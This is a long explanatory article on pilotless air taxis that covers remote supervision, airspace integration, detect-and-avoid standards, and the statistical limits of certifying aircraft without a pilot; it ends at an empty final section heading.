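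People seem to move towards management by exception even when nobody tells them to. In Xu and colleagues' study, some pilots improved the routes as they went along when supervising five drones, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone until an alert sounded. One pilot said the priority with a large fleet was to keep everyone safe, because there was no attention left for improving the plan.

But management by exception works only for problems the automation can detect. If an aircraft miscalculates its remaining battery power and sends no alert, a supervisor with one aircraft might notice the odd figures, but a supervisor with ten is less likely to be looking at them. When an alert arrives, the supervisor may have paid no attention to that flight for 20 minutes, and has to work out what is happening before choosing what to do.

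A supervisor who manages by exception can therefore control slow decisions that the aircraft refers to them, such as where to take a sick passenger. The supervisor has little control over fast problems or faults that the automation misses, so the aircraft must be able to handle those safely by itself.

Boeing's other protection is to let supervisors hand over aircraft. If one flight has an emergency, its supervisor concentrates on it and passes the others to colleagues. In a NASA study, *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff took experts through scenarios in which remote pilots pass large cargo aircraft to one another. A transfer takes some time because the new supervisor has to learn where the aircraft is, how much power it has left and what air traffic control has approved.

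The colleagues also need spare capacity. Suppose ten supervisors are looking after 30 aircraft, three each, when one aircraft has an emergency. While its supervisor handles only that aircraft, the other nine have 29 to look after, so at least two of them must take a fourth. To stay within the limit of three, the company would need an eleventh supervisor on duty, which would reduce the actual ratio to about 2.7 aircraft per person.

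One spare supervisor is enough for a single emergency, but not for a storm that affects half the fleet and keeps nearly every supervisor busy at once. The company would have to call in more supervisors before the storm arrived or fly fewer aircraft. If the weather were so bad that each aircraft needed its own supervisor, a company with one supervisor for every three aircraft would have to ground two-thirds of its fleet and lose the revenue from those flights. The savings from sharing supervisors therefore depend partly on the weather.

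## How piloted and pilotless aircraft could share the same airspace

A supervisor can command only their own company's aircraft, but an air taxi will also meet airliners, police helicopters, delivery drones and private pilots, some of whom are not in radio contact with anyone. Keeping these aircraft apart now depends on people who can look, listen and speak, and nearly every plan for pilotless flight replaces some of those people with equipment.

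### How aircraft stay apart today

Aircraft have several layers of protection against collisions. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) explains how ICAO sorts them. Lacher compiled the paper from the discussions of an expert group that NASA brought together, but it does not represent NASA's official position.

To prevent collisions, planners first use schedules, published routes and delays on the ground to stop too many aircraft from reaching the same place at once. Controllers then keep instrument flights apart, usually by three or five nautical miles (about 5.5 or 9 kilometres) or by height. Pilots flying visually keep themselves apart by looking out for other aircraft, and no rule sets a numerical minimum distance. They must also stay well away from clouds so that they have time to see an instrument flight coming out of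 one. If these measures fail, a pilot swerves at the last moment or follows an instruction from the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS).

Planning doesn't need anyone on board. Controllers' instructions need a person who understands and follows them, but that person could be on the ground. An autopilot can carry out TCAS's orders. Looking out of the window is the only layer that needs a person in the aircraft. Lascara, Lacher and colleagues conclude in *Urban Air Mobility Airspace Integration Concepts* that an aircraft with no pilot on board can't comply with visual flight rules as they stand.

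ICAO also wants it to be clear who must keep an aircraft away from each kind of hazard, a role it calls the "predetermined separator". A controller might be the separator for other traffic, and the pilot for hills and storms. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had orders from two separators and obeyed the wrong one, so a new arrangement has to specify the separator for each hazard before takeoff.

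### Seeing without eyes

Detect and avoid systems use sensors and software to replace a pilot's lookout. The sensors find other aircraft, and the software predicts their paths and chooses a manoeuvre to keep clear of them. Cooperative aircraft, which broadcast their position, are easy to find with a radio receiver. Finding non-cooperative aircraft requires radar, cameras or similar sensors, either on the pilotless aircraft or on the ground.

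Under the rules, pilots must stay "well clear" of one another and judge the distance themselves, but software needs a number. In the American technical standard, according to Lacher, the minimum for cooperative traffic en route is 4,000 feet horizontally, plus a 35-second time margin that increases the distance if the aircraft are closing quickly. For non-cooperative traffic it is 2,200 feet (670 metres) with no time margin. For either kind of traffic, a vertical separation of at least 450 feet is also enough.

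It seems odd that the standard requires less distance from the aircraft that are harder to detect. This is probably because onboard sensors can't reliably detect them from far enough away to maintain the larger distance.

An imperfect detect and avoid system can still do better than a pilot, because people are not very good at spotting other aircraft. A small aircraft on a collision course stays at the same place on the windscreen and looks tiny until shortly before impact. In a 1991 report for Australia's air safety investigators, Alan Hobbs cited flight tests in which pilots searched about eight times as effectively when an alert told them where to look. Sensors can also cover every direction at once, and radar works through cloud.

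During approach and departure, reflections from the ground can hide other aircraft from onboard sensors, and Lacher suggests that ground-based sensors may have to detect them. This limitation is serious for air taxis, which will spend much of each flight taking off or landing.

The technology for detecting cooperative aircraft, which broadcast their position, is fairly mature, but the technology for detecting other aircraft is not. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* lists the lack of a reliable way for drones to detect these other aircraft among the main unsolved problems. An air taxi can carry a bigger radar than a delivery drone, though the weight will reduce its range or the number of passengers it can carry. Kopardekar says in *Airspace Integration Considerations for Increasingly Autonomous Flight and Operations*, a NASA overview, that regulators still need research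 before they can finalise the requirements.

American drone operators who want to fly a drone out of their sight need a waiver or exemption, and must show how they will avoid other aircraft. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that existing technology doesn't let drones and other aircraft communicate in both directions. GAO recommended that the FAA set technical milestones and decide who is responsible for reaching them, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

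### Who must broadcast, and who gives way

The simplest way to help a pilotless aircraft detect others is to require every aircraft to broadcast its position. The standard system is ADS-B, in which an aircraft determines its position by satellite navigation and transmits it by radio. In the United States, most aircraft must have ADS-B within 30 nautical miles of the busiest airports. Aircraft built without an engine-driven electrical system are exempt in parts of that area, and in much of the country no aircraft has to broadcast.

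The argument over broadcasting is now also about right of way. When two aircraft converge, the one that has the other on its right normally gives way. This works only if at least one pilot sees the other aircraft, and a pilotless aircraft can follow the rule only as well as its sensors allow.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones flying beyond their operators' sight. Under it, a piloted aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position would often have to give way to a drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the controlled airspace around busier airports, and for the most densely populated areas. The rule would cover aircraft up to 1,320 pounds, which excludes air taxis. But the experts in Lacher's group expected it to set a precedent for larger aircraft, because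 these would rely on much the same technology as the drones.

The proposal attracted more than 3,100 comments. NATA's *FAA Reopens Comment Period on BVLOS Operations* (2026), a notice from an American aviation trade association, reports that over half dealt with right of way. Commenters complained that the rules would vary confusingly from place to place and doubted that pilots could in practice give way to drones. In January the FAA asked for further comments on right of way and on broadcasting equipment. The final rule was due by December 7, 2026, and on December 3 it was still under government review.

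General-aviation pilots have several reasons to object. A drone may be too small for a pilot to see in time, so the pilot may be unable to give way to it. Broadcasting an aircraft's position would let drones locate it, but its pilot still wouldn't know where the drones are. General Aviation News' *The Sky is Getting Crowded* (2026) describes invisible traffic as a bigger challenge than the "wasp nest" of symbols that pilots already see on their displays near busy airports. Private pilots would also have to buy equipment mainly to benefit companies that started using the airspace after they did, and some old aircraft have no electrical system to power it.

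Drone companies reply that anyone who shares a space with others should be visible to them. Cars need lights at night for a similar reason. Smith, in *The Four Pillars of a Truly Global, Interoperable Airspace*, reports a talk by Peter Sachs of Zipline, a drone delivery company, who wants every aircraft to be electronically visible. Smith adds that a single aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position makes the predictions of every automated aircraft near it less certain, and that encryption could keep a pilot's identity private. The equipment need not be expensive. *GAO report*, a commentary by the consultancy JDA Solutions, lists portable ADS-B devices and mobile phone networks among GAO's options for making aircraft visible.

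This is a good argument that universal broadcasting would prevent collisions, but not that private pilots should pay for it. If drone and air taxi companies gain most from having other aircraft broadcast their positions, they could buy portable transmitters for people who don't have one, which might cost less than putting better radar on every aircraft.

Even a universal requirement to broadcast wouldn't make every aircraft visible. Batteries run out, people forget to switch on their transmitters, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation. If 99% of aircraft broadcast, a fleet that passes 1,000 other aircraft a day will still meet about ten that don't. Broadcasting also has limited capacity. In a report for NASA, *Adaptive Airborne Separation to Enable UAM Autonomy in Mixed Airspace*, Cotton (2020) expects far more new aircraft than ADS-B can handle. American rules currently forbid pilotless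 aircraft from transmitting on ADS-B unless they have a flight plan and are in contact with a controller.

### Spoken instructions and shared plans

Controllers speak to many aircraft on one frequency and expect a prompt answer from each. If an aircraft is pilotless, the controller has to speak to a supervisor instead, sometimes by satellite, which adds delay. A supervisor responsible for several aircraft may also hear from two controllers at once on different frequencies. Lacher's group worried that controllers would respond by leaving larger gaps between aircraft, so that fewer could use the airspace.

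One suggestion is for a company to give each remote pilot all its aircraft in a single controller's area. The pilot would then listen to one frequency and talk to one controller. When an aircraft crossed into the next area, both the controller and the remote pilot would hand it over to colleagues. This would make conversations simpler, but the company would need someone on duty for every area its aircraft might enter, including those they would enter only to avoid a storm. Controllers also split and combine their areas during the day, sometimes at short notice. And a controller who hears the same voice answer for six aircraft could mix them up.

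Data messages would avoid some of these problems, because a computer can deliver an instruction to the right aircraft and a supervisor can reread it. Airliners already use them over oceans, where there is usually time to wait for a reply, but they are much less established for urgent instructions at low altitude. Wisk therefore plans to use voice at first and move to data messages later, according to *Taking full advantage of automation capabilities*, an article published by CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers.

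An aircraft with no supervisor would have to understand speech. Kopardekar says reliable speech recognition for air traffic control is still a research topic. Understanding speech would be even harder at small airfields without a tower, where pilots announce their positions to one another and fit themselves into the queue to land. An aircraft there has to work out from a few words where someone is and what they are about to do.

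Shared flight plans reduce the need for voice communication. If every operator tells a common system where its aircraft will be and when, software can find conflicts many minutes ahead and adjust a departure time or a route. Small drones already use such traffic systems. Kopardekar reports that NASA's trials showed these systems could handle more drones without overloading controllers. It is an open question whether they would work alongside piloted aircraft in all kinds of airspace.

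Visual flights are the main gap in planning, since most don't file a plan and a private pilot may change course to take another look at a lake. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the drone company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagree about how much to rely on planning to prevent conflicts before a flight, rather than resolving them during it.

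Sharing airspace is harder when aircraft fly at different speeds. Kopardekar used to show audiences a picture of a road in India with a bus, a rickshaw, bicycles, pedestrians and a cow. The traffic moved at the cow's speed, and nobody knew what the cow intended to do. An eVTOL flying at 120 knots three nautical miles behind an 80-knot helicopter will catch it in four and a half minutes. Slow aircraft can't always speed up, and aeroplanes can't stop to let others pass.

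Reaction times differ too. An automated aircraft may start turning within a second of receiving a command, while a private pilot first has to hear it, understand it and move the controls. Controllers' software would need data on how quickly each type can climb, turn and respond. Kopardekar suggests separate lanes for aircraft of different abilities, like those on a motorway, but these would leave less airspace for anyone who couldn't use them.

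### Four ways of dividing control

The most cautious arrangement is to treat a pilotless air taxi as an ordinary instrument flight. Wisk plans to start this way, flying below 4,000 feet without any changes to American airspace. Controllers would decide how to separate the air taxi from other instrument flights, and its supervisor would send it instructions using a keyboard and screen.

Controllers already know how to do this, which is a great advantage, but it limits how many aircraft can fly. At 120 knots, aircraft three nautical miles apart pass a given point every minute and a half, which is 40 an hour on a route at one height. With four passengers in each, that is 160 people an hour, about as many as one Airbus A320 carries. Cotton calculates that just one drone for every 100 cars in the Dallas–Fort Worth area would mean 50,000 drones, and thinks that many would overwhelm controllers.

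A company could use instrument rules for only part of a flight. In one version that Lacher describes, a remote pilot handling a single aircraft would talk to controllers as the aircraft left a busy airport, then hand it over to a supervisor handling several aircraft once it reached quieter airspace. A remote pilot could take over again for the landing or in an emergency.

Separate corridors would keep air taxis away from most other traffic. Regulators would decide where the corridors ran and who could use them. Inside the corridors, every aircraft would have similar equipment and follow the same rules, which suits computers. But people who had used that airspace freely would have to fly around it or meet its requirements. Cotton also doubts that reserving airspace for individual flights could work for large numbers of aircraft. In one of NASA's most advanced drone trials, in Reno, five real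 drones and 15 simulated ones counted as high density.

Lacher's group preferred a less exclusive version. Controllers would mark out airspace they seldom use, and software would grant pilotless aircraft permission to enter it. Small drones in the United States already get permission to fly near airports this way, often within seconds. Other aircraft could still use the area, and pilotless aircraft would have to avoid them. Controllers could close the area to new arrivals when they needed the space.

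Digital traffic services would take over the job of organising traffic from controllers. SkyGrid, which Archer bought along with Wisk, wants a computer system on the ground to keep air taxis apart in dedicated airspace. Its *Airspace Integration of Autonomous Flight* argues that detect-and-avoid systems can handle immediate hazards but can't coordinate dense traffic. A system that tracks every aircraft can delay one flight slightly to prevent three conflicts later, but it can also make the same mistake for all of them at once. Lacher notes that regulators would have to oversee any private company that supplies information safety depends on.

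*Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (Loures, Raffo and Pena, 2026) proposes a way to divide decisions between such a service and the aircraft. The service tracks which drones occupy which points and corridors, and sends them a list of forbidden moves. Each drone then looks several moves ahead, plans its own most efficient route that avoids everything on the list, makes one move and plans again. The safety guarantee holds if every drone has the current list and obeys it, so it wouldn't cover a helicopter that isn't connected to the system.

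New flight rules could instead let aircraft separate themselves. Under Cotton's proposal, automated aircraft would share their intended flight paths, use approved software to stay apart, and give way to all piloted flights. Controllers would see them but would not be responsible for separating them. Lacher's group discussed a similar idea, in which pilotless aircraft would behave like visual flights but use sensors instead of eyes, and could also fly through cloud. A controller might then warn an airline pilot in cloud about a nearby pilotless aircraft that the pilot could not see. The group therefore suggested a special transponder code to show controllers that the pilotless aircraft could keep clear by itself.

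Two of the proposals are easy to confuse because both are abbreviated AFR. Cotton's Autonomous Flight Rules would have the aircraft make the decisions, while SkyGrid's Automated Flight Rules would leave most of them to a computer on the ground.

In simulations, self-separation works well when everyone takes part. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (Murthy, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies methods developed in computing for sharing a cable or a processor to places where air corridors cross. In one method, the routes take turns having priority. Another gives priority to the aircraft nearest the crossing, and a third makes aircraft that get in each other's way wait for a random time before trying again. Two of the three methods need no central controller.

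With these methods, the number of times aircraft came too close fell to zero, but flights took longer, especially in heavy traffic. When some aircraft ignored the turn order, the methods could no longer guarantee separation, although they still did much better than having no turns. The simulation also assumed that aircraft could stop and hover while they waited, which would quickly drain the battery of a real eVTOL. A practical version would need to slow aircraft much earlier.

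| Arrangement | Who keeps the aircraft apart | What the supervisor does | What happens if the service fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing instrument rules | Controllers | Carries out their instructions or explains why the aircraft can't | The aircraft follows its last approved route, using its own sensors to avoid others |
| Separate corridors | Whoever manages the corridor, or the aircraft themselves | Requests entry and monitors the flight | Nobody new may enter, and aircraft already inside finish their flights |
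| Digital traffic service | A company's computers on the ground | Deals with problems the service can't solve | Each aircraft relies on its stored plan and its own sensors |
| Self-separation | The aircraft | Chooses the destination and can change the plan | There is no central service to fail, but others must avoid any aircraft that stops sharing its position |

The supervisor could remain pilot in command under all four, and would be legally in charge if a service failed. But the supervisor could do little if a digital service stopped while 200 aircraft were flying, so companies that want to use such a service need aircraft that can land safely without it. Jamming could also deprive all self-separating aircraft of satellite navigation at once.

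### A silent helicopter crosses the route

Suppose an air taxi is cruising at 60 metres a second (about 117 knots). A piloted helicopter approaches from its right at 45 metres a second, at the same height and at right angles to its path. If neither changes course, they will collide. The helicopter has no position broadcast or working transponder. The distance between the two aircraft shrinks by:

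√(60² + 45²) = 75 metres a second

The helicopter is on the air taxi's right, so the air taxi should give way.

Under existing instrument rules, a controller's radar might pick up the helicopter's reflection but would not show the helicopter's height. Suppose the radar picks it up when the helicopter and the air taxi are nine kilometres apart, two minutes before they would collide. The controller takes 20 seconds to notice the problem and ten to call the supervisor. The supervisor takes ten seconds to repeat the instruction and enter a turn, and the air taxi responds five seconds later, 75 seconds before the collision would have happened. A 30-degree turn to the right takes it behind the helicopter, with more than a kilometre and a half between them.

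In some airspace the controller only has to warn the air taxi about visual traffic, so the supervisor would have to decide on the turn. If tall buildings hid the helicopter from the radar until it was within about 3.4 kilometres, the 45 seconds needed to notice it and talk would use up all the time available, and the air taxi would have to avoid the helicopter on its own.

Under self-separation, the air taxi would have to do that from the start. The air taxis have one another's plans, but the helicopter isn't part of the system, and no controller is responsible for looking out for it. Whether the air taxi can avoid the helicopter depends on how far away its sensors can detect it. The table assumes that the software takes five seconds to confirm the detection, then turns the aircraft 30 degrees to the right at three degrees a second.

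| Distance at which the sensors find the helicopter | Time left before a collision | Closest the two aircraft come |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 40 seconds | about 700 m |
| 2 km | 27 seconds | about 390 m |
| 1.5 km | 20 seconds | about 230 m |
| 1 km | 13 seconds | about 80 m |

The air taxi has to detect the helicopter from nearly three kilometres away to stay outside the 670-metre limit for non-cooperative traffic. If it detects the helicopter at one kilometre, it avoids a collision but passes close enough to frighten the people on board both aircraft. A climb or descent during the turn would increase the distance between them.

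The helicopter's pilot might also see the air taxi and turn left to pass behind it. If the air taxi turned right at the same time to pass behind the helicopter, the two turns would partly cancel out and bring the aircraft closer together. Clear right-of-way rules are meant to prevent this. For the same reason, a rule that changes with location, or with whether an aircraft's transmitter is working, could be dangerous even if each part of it were sensible.

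Controllers give the air taxi an extra chance to avoid the helicopter, but their orders could conflict with its software. For example, a controller might tell the supervisor to turn the air taxi left just after the software has turned it right. As with TCAS, the last-second manoeuvre could take precedence until the danger has passed. Self-separation avoids conflicting orders because there is only one decision-maker, but nobody would notice if it missed something.

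If the helicopter had been broadcasting its position, the air taxi could have detected it several minutes away and avoided it by changing speed slightly, under either arrangement.

### An air taxi maker's case for a pilot

Xue, Zeng and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* (*Aerospace*, 2026) that air taxis should keep a pilot for now because of such encounters. All four authors work for Aerofugia, a Chinese company developing the AE200, an eVTOL with controls for a pilot. They declare that they did the research independently, but their employer would benefit if regulators agreed with them.

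Xue and colleagues first simulated an eVTOL coming in to land while an out-of-control drone flew nearby. The eVTOL flew forward at 20 metres a second and descended from 150 metres to 50 in about 50 seconds. The drone flew at roughly ten metres a second in a random direction. They counted a collision if the two aircraft came within ten metres of each other, which happened in 18 of 10,000 runs, or 0.18%. In far more runs, the closest distance was between 100 and 200 metres, which they regard as close enough to require monitoring and perhaps a decision.

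Every run put a drone close to the landing path, so the 0.18% doesn't predict how often air taxis will hit drones. The number of near encounters also depends on the size of the simulated airspace, which was only 150 metres wide. More importantly, the eVTOL never tried to avoid the drone, because the simulation included neither a pilot nor a detect-and-avoid system. It therefore can't show which of the two would have prevented more of the 18 collisions. A drone may be especially hard for a pilot to spot.

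The argument for a pilot comes from a separate calculation, and that one isn't about traffic. It concerns the failure of a motor at the same time as the software that should compensate for it. The target is that this happens no more than once in 100 million flight hours. Xue and colleagues estimate that the AE200 meets the target without a pilot in ordinary conditions. They then assume that crowded city flying makes the combined failure 100 times more likely, or once in a million hours, and that a pilot fails to save the aircraft one time in 100:

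1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000

The pilot brings the risk back exactly to the target, but only because of the two numbers, which were assumed rather than measured. The pilot's failure rate comes from general methods for estimating human error, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on eVTOL pilots. If pilots failed one time in ten, the risk would be ten times the target.

One in ten is plausible. The pilot would have to realise that the software had failed, find the right switch on an overhead panel, shut down the correct motor and steady the aircraft with the sticks, probably at low altitude. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had a simpler task and more height, and still crashed. The calculation treats the two failures as independent, although whatever confused the software might well confuse the pilot too, as Xue and colleagues partly recognise. It also counts only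 the accidents a pilot might prevent, and leaves out any the pilot might cause on a flight where everything was working.

Their point about false alarms is more persuasive. In their example, 500 air taxis each make 20 flights of 15 minutes a day, and the sensors report something that isn't there once in every 10,000 minutes:

500 × 20 × 15 ÷ 10,000 = 15 false alarms a day

Some false alarms would come during take-off or landing, when an unnecessary swerve is most dangerous. A pilot could look out, see that the sky was empty and cancel the avoidance manoeuvre. But after a few false alarms, the pilot might cancel a manoeuvre needed to avoid a drone too small to see. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to give pilots and software the same mixture of real and false alarms, and count the needless swerves as well as the collisions.

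## What would show that an aircraft is safe without a pilot

To judge whether a new aircraft is safe before any accidents happen, regulators ask its manufacturer to list what could go wrong, estimate how often each problem will occur, and keep the worst ones extremely rare. Manufacturers have always made these estimates assuming that a pilot is on board, so a company that wants to leave the pilot out has to redo many of them.

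### One in a billion

Engineers call each item on the list a failure condition. Losing all electrical power is one, and so is displaying a false airspeed. The American rule for large aeroplanes, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", each hazardous one "extremely remote" and each major one "remote". Engineers usually turn these words into numbers:

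| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Safety margins shrink significantly, or the crew's workload rises significantly | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew is too overloaded to work reliably, or a few people die or suffer serious injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many people die, usually because the aircraft is lost | 1 in a billion |

No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must also eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, because a failed backup can go unnoticed until the main system fails too. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to show that a design meets these requirements, but companies may propose others.

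The billion came from old accident records. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of their systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a design might have 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk among them:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each way of losing the aircraft, and the total risk of losing it can be much higher. Small aeroplanes often have less strict limits, but EASA applies the one-in-a-billion limit to eVTOLs that carry paying passengers or fly over cities.

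### How certification counts on the pilot

The severity of a failure depends partly on what the crew can do about it. Under the FAA's earlier guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), single failures should not significantly reduce "the ability of the crew to cope".

Suppose an aircraft loses its airspeed readings. If a trained pilot can hold the nose and engine power steady until they return, engineers might rate the failure as major and allow it once in 100,000 hours. With no pilot, and nothing to do the pilot's job, the same failure could be catastrophic and would have to be 10,000 times rarer. A manufacturer is unlikely to improve its sensors that much. It would probably add software that responds to the failure, and the software could get it wrong only once in 10,000 times:

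1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody has held pilots to this standard. The BEA found that crews who lost their speed readings on flights before Air France Flight 447 had not used the emergency manoeuvre either. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major" because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds. A developer could reasonably argue that relying on pilots has hidden weak designs, and that engineers who can't rely on a pilot will have to fix them.

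But the list contains only failures that somebody thought of. Pilots also deal with some that nobody listed, and the manufacturer's calculations don't include this. Removing the pilot can therefore make an aircraft more dangerous without changing any number in its safety assessment.

The manufacturer also needs new evidence for jobs that today's certification leaves to the pilot:

| What the pilot does now | What could replace it | What the company would have to show |
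|---|---|---|
| Sees that the landing pad is clear | Cameras, radar or staff at the pad | They detect a child or a loose sheet of plastic in any permitted weather |
| Notices smoke or an odd vibration | Sensors in the cabin and motors | They detect the problem early enough, with few false alarms |
| Decides that an instrument is wrong | Software that compares sensors | It still chooses correctly when two sensors fail in the same way |
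| Abandons a take-off or landing | Automatic limits | They work in gusts and after a motor failure |
| Improvises when no procedure fits | A supervisor, or a general emergency landing function | It works on failures the designers had not seen |

If the company counts on a supervisor for any of these jobs, it also has to show that the radio link will work and that the supervisor will respond in time.

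### Why test flights can't prove it

If an aircraft fails at random, at an average rate of *r* times an hour, the chance that it completes *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*rn*). Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 5% gives:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure. The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year.

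| Limit per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 15 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,500 years |

The test can also fail aircraft that meet the limit. An aircraft that exactly met it would have a 5% chance of completing the hours without a failure, and one with a failure rate ten times lower would have a 74% chance. If one failure occurred, the fleet would need about 4.7/*r* hours, and the test would take 24 years instead of 15.

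Software updates make this worse, because the earlier record comes from flights with the old software. Most of that evidence may still be valid after a small change, but it may not be after a change to the flight control software.

EHang has the longest record of any pilotless passenger aircraft. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries and, based on the company's account, calls them safe. It attributes them all to the EH216-S, but 吴 attributes them to the whole EH216 series. If none had a fatal accident, the upper 95% confidence limit on the fatal accident rate is 3 in 100,000, or about one in 33,000 flights. A passenger on an airline jet has about a one in five million chance of being in a fatal accident, so EHang's record can't rule out a risk 150 times as high, though the aircraft could also be safer than an airliner.

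### How airliners pass

Manufacturers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often a dangerous combination will occur, rather than flying an airliner for three billion hours before selling it. If an aircraft has three flight computers that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a trillion.

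The weak point is the assumption that the computers fail independently. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables all three, such as water in the bay where they sit, the aircraft loses all of them once in ten million hours. That is 100 times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

Software is harder still, because programs don't wear out. A programming mistake has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and then it affects every computer running the same program. Regulators require a strict development process instead of estimating the probability of such failures. Engineers must trace the code back to written requirements, review it independently and test every decision it can make. So nobody has directly proved that today's airliner software meets the one-in-a-billion limit either, and it would be unfair to demand such proof only from pilotless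 aircraft. The process has a good record, but mostly on aircraft with two pilots.

### What driverless cars can prove

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has much better statistics. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, the company found that over more than 270 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

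This works because injury crashes are common. If comparable drivers had four in every million miles, they would have 1,080 over the same distance, and an 82% reduction would leave about 190. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, but the result still depends on Waymo having chosen a fair comparison.

The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving over Waymo's distance would lead to about three deaths. Even a record of no deaths would be barely enough to show that Waymo's cars were less deadly than average.

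At 120 miles an hour, an air taxi fleet would cover 270 million miles in 2.25 million hours, roughly a year's flying for 1,000 aircraft. If nobody died, that would show only that the fatal accident rate was below one in 750,000 hours, which is still far above one in ten million. An air taxi company also has no large fleet of piloted air taxis for comparison. And when an aircraft's software can't handle a situation, the aircraft can't brake to a stop as a car often can, so it has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land.

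The company could count hard landings, close passes and unplanned diversions, which happen more often than fatal accidents. These counts are useful if the incidents have the same causes as fatal accidents. But a fleet could land smoothly every day and still have a fatal fault that appears only when a particular sensor fails.

### Evidence from the design

Wisk avoids learned systems and uses conventional software. Engineers can check each part against its specification, and for small programs they can sometimes prove mathematically that the program meets it. This approach fits existing rules. In a 2021 report for NASA, *A Systematic Approach to Developing Paths Towards Airborne Vehicle Autonomy*, Vajda and Maris found that certification at the time offered no path to compliance for non-deterministic AI.

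Conventional methods can't show that the specification was right. MCAS was conventional software too, and its main fault was a design that relied on one sensor. Some jobs also can't be completely specified. For example, nobody can list every way a person on a landing pad might appear on camera at dusk. The company can avoid part of this problem by fencing the pad and paying someone to watch it.

Another option is to let a learned system fly while a simple conventional program monitors it. For example, a neural network might guide the landing while the monitor checks that the aircraft stays inside a safe corridor and doesn't descend too fast. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the monitor hands control to a basic backup that climbs away. Auto GCAS monitors fighter pilots in much the same way.

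The monitor is small enough to test thoroughly, and the network no longer has to be nearly perfect. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in a million, the combination meets the one-in-a-billion limit. But this again assumes that the two fail independently, and the monitor can catch only errors that break one of its rules. For example, it can detect that the aircraft is descending too fast, but not that the network has misclassified a person as a shadow, unless it has its own way of detecting people. The backup must also be safe to use at any moment, including with a nearly empty battery.

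EASA's approach to the learned part of the system is learning assurance. Since engineers can't trace a network's behaviour to written rules, they have to justify the data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* compares this to checking that a student has studied the right material and can pass an exam with new questions. The company defines the operating domain, meaning the conditions the system is for, and shows that its data represent them. It then tests the system on data the system has not seen. In its conference paper, EASA also asks for robustness tests, evidence from abnormal and borderline conditions, and monitoring in service to detect changes in the conditions or the system's performance.

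By the same 3/*n* rule, a company needs about three million independent test pictures with no mistakes to show that a landing camera misreads fewer than one in a million. A camera can take thousands of pictures during one landing, but they are nearly identical, so together they count for little more than one. Even a perfect result is evidence only for the kinds of conditions tested, so the aircraft also needs a reliable way to detect that it has left its operating domain.

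The European Cockpit Association objects that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions, according to Halldale. Examiners can't inspect a pilot's brain either, but they can license pilots after watching them for a few hours because people resemble one another, and someone who can land in light rain will also recognise a truck parked on the runway. A neural network can land in light rain and still fail to recognise the truck, so the comparison with human pilots is a weak defence of black box systems.

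### Cargo first

Vajda and Maris write that regulators rely heavily on service history, which a company with a new aircraft can't build up until it has permission to fly a lot. They suggest automating in steps, each close to what existing rules allow. Their four example paths are cargo flights between towns, aerial firefighting, airliners with one pilot and dense urban air taxi traffic. They conclude that full autonomy is attainable in the medium term for particular uses.

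Cargo is an obvious place to start because the aircraft can fly with nobody on board. Suppose 100 automated cargo planes each fly 1,000 hours a year. After three years without a fatal accident, the operator could be 95% confident that the fatal accident rate was below one in 100,000 hours, which is roughly the rate for American general aviation. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in ten million hours would take the same fleet 300 years without a fatal accident.

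Pilotless cargo flights would give engineers a lot of practical experience with radio links, weather and air traffic control. Engineers would learn much less about air taxis, because a Cessna Caravan flying between rural airports has few parts in common with an eVTOL landing on a roof. The flights would also put people under the flight path at risk, even if the aircraft carried only parcels.

A company can collect evidence before giving the software any control by running it on a piloted aircraft, recording what it would have done and comparing this with what the pilot did. EASA's draft concept paper allows for such "shadow operations", according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. They are a cheap and safe way to find differences between the software's decisions and the pilot's, but they can't show how a flight would have ended if the software had been in control.

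### The rules in December 2026

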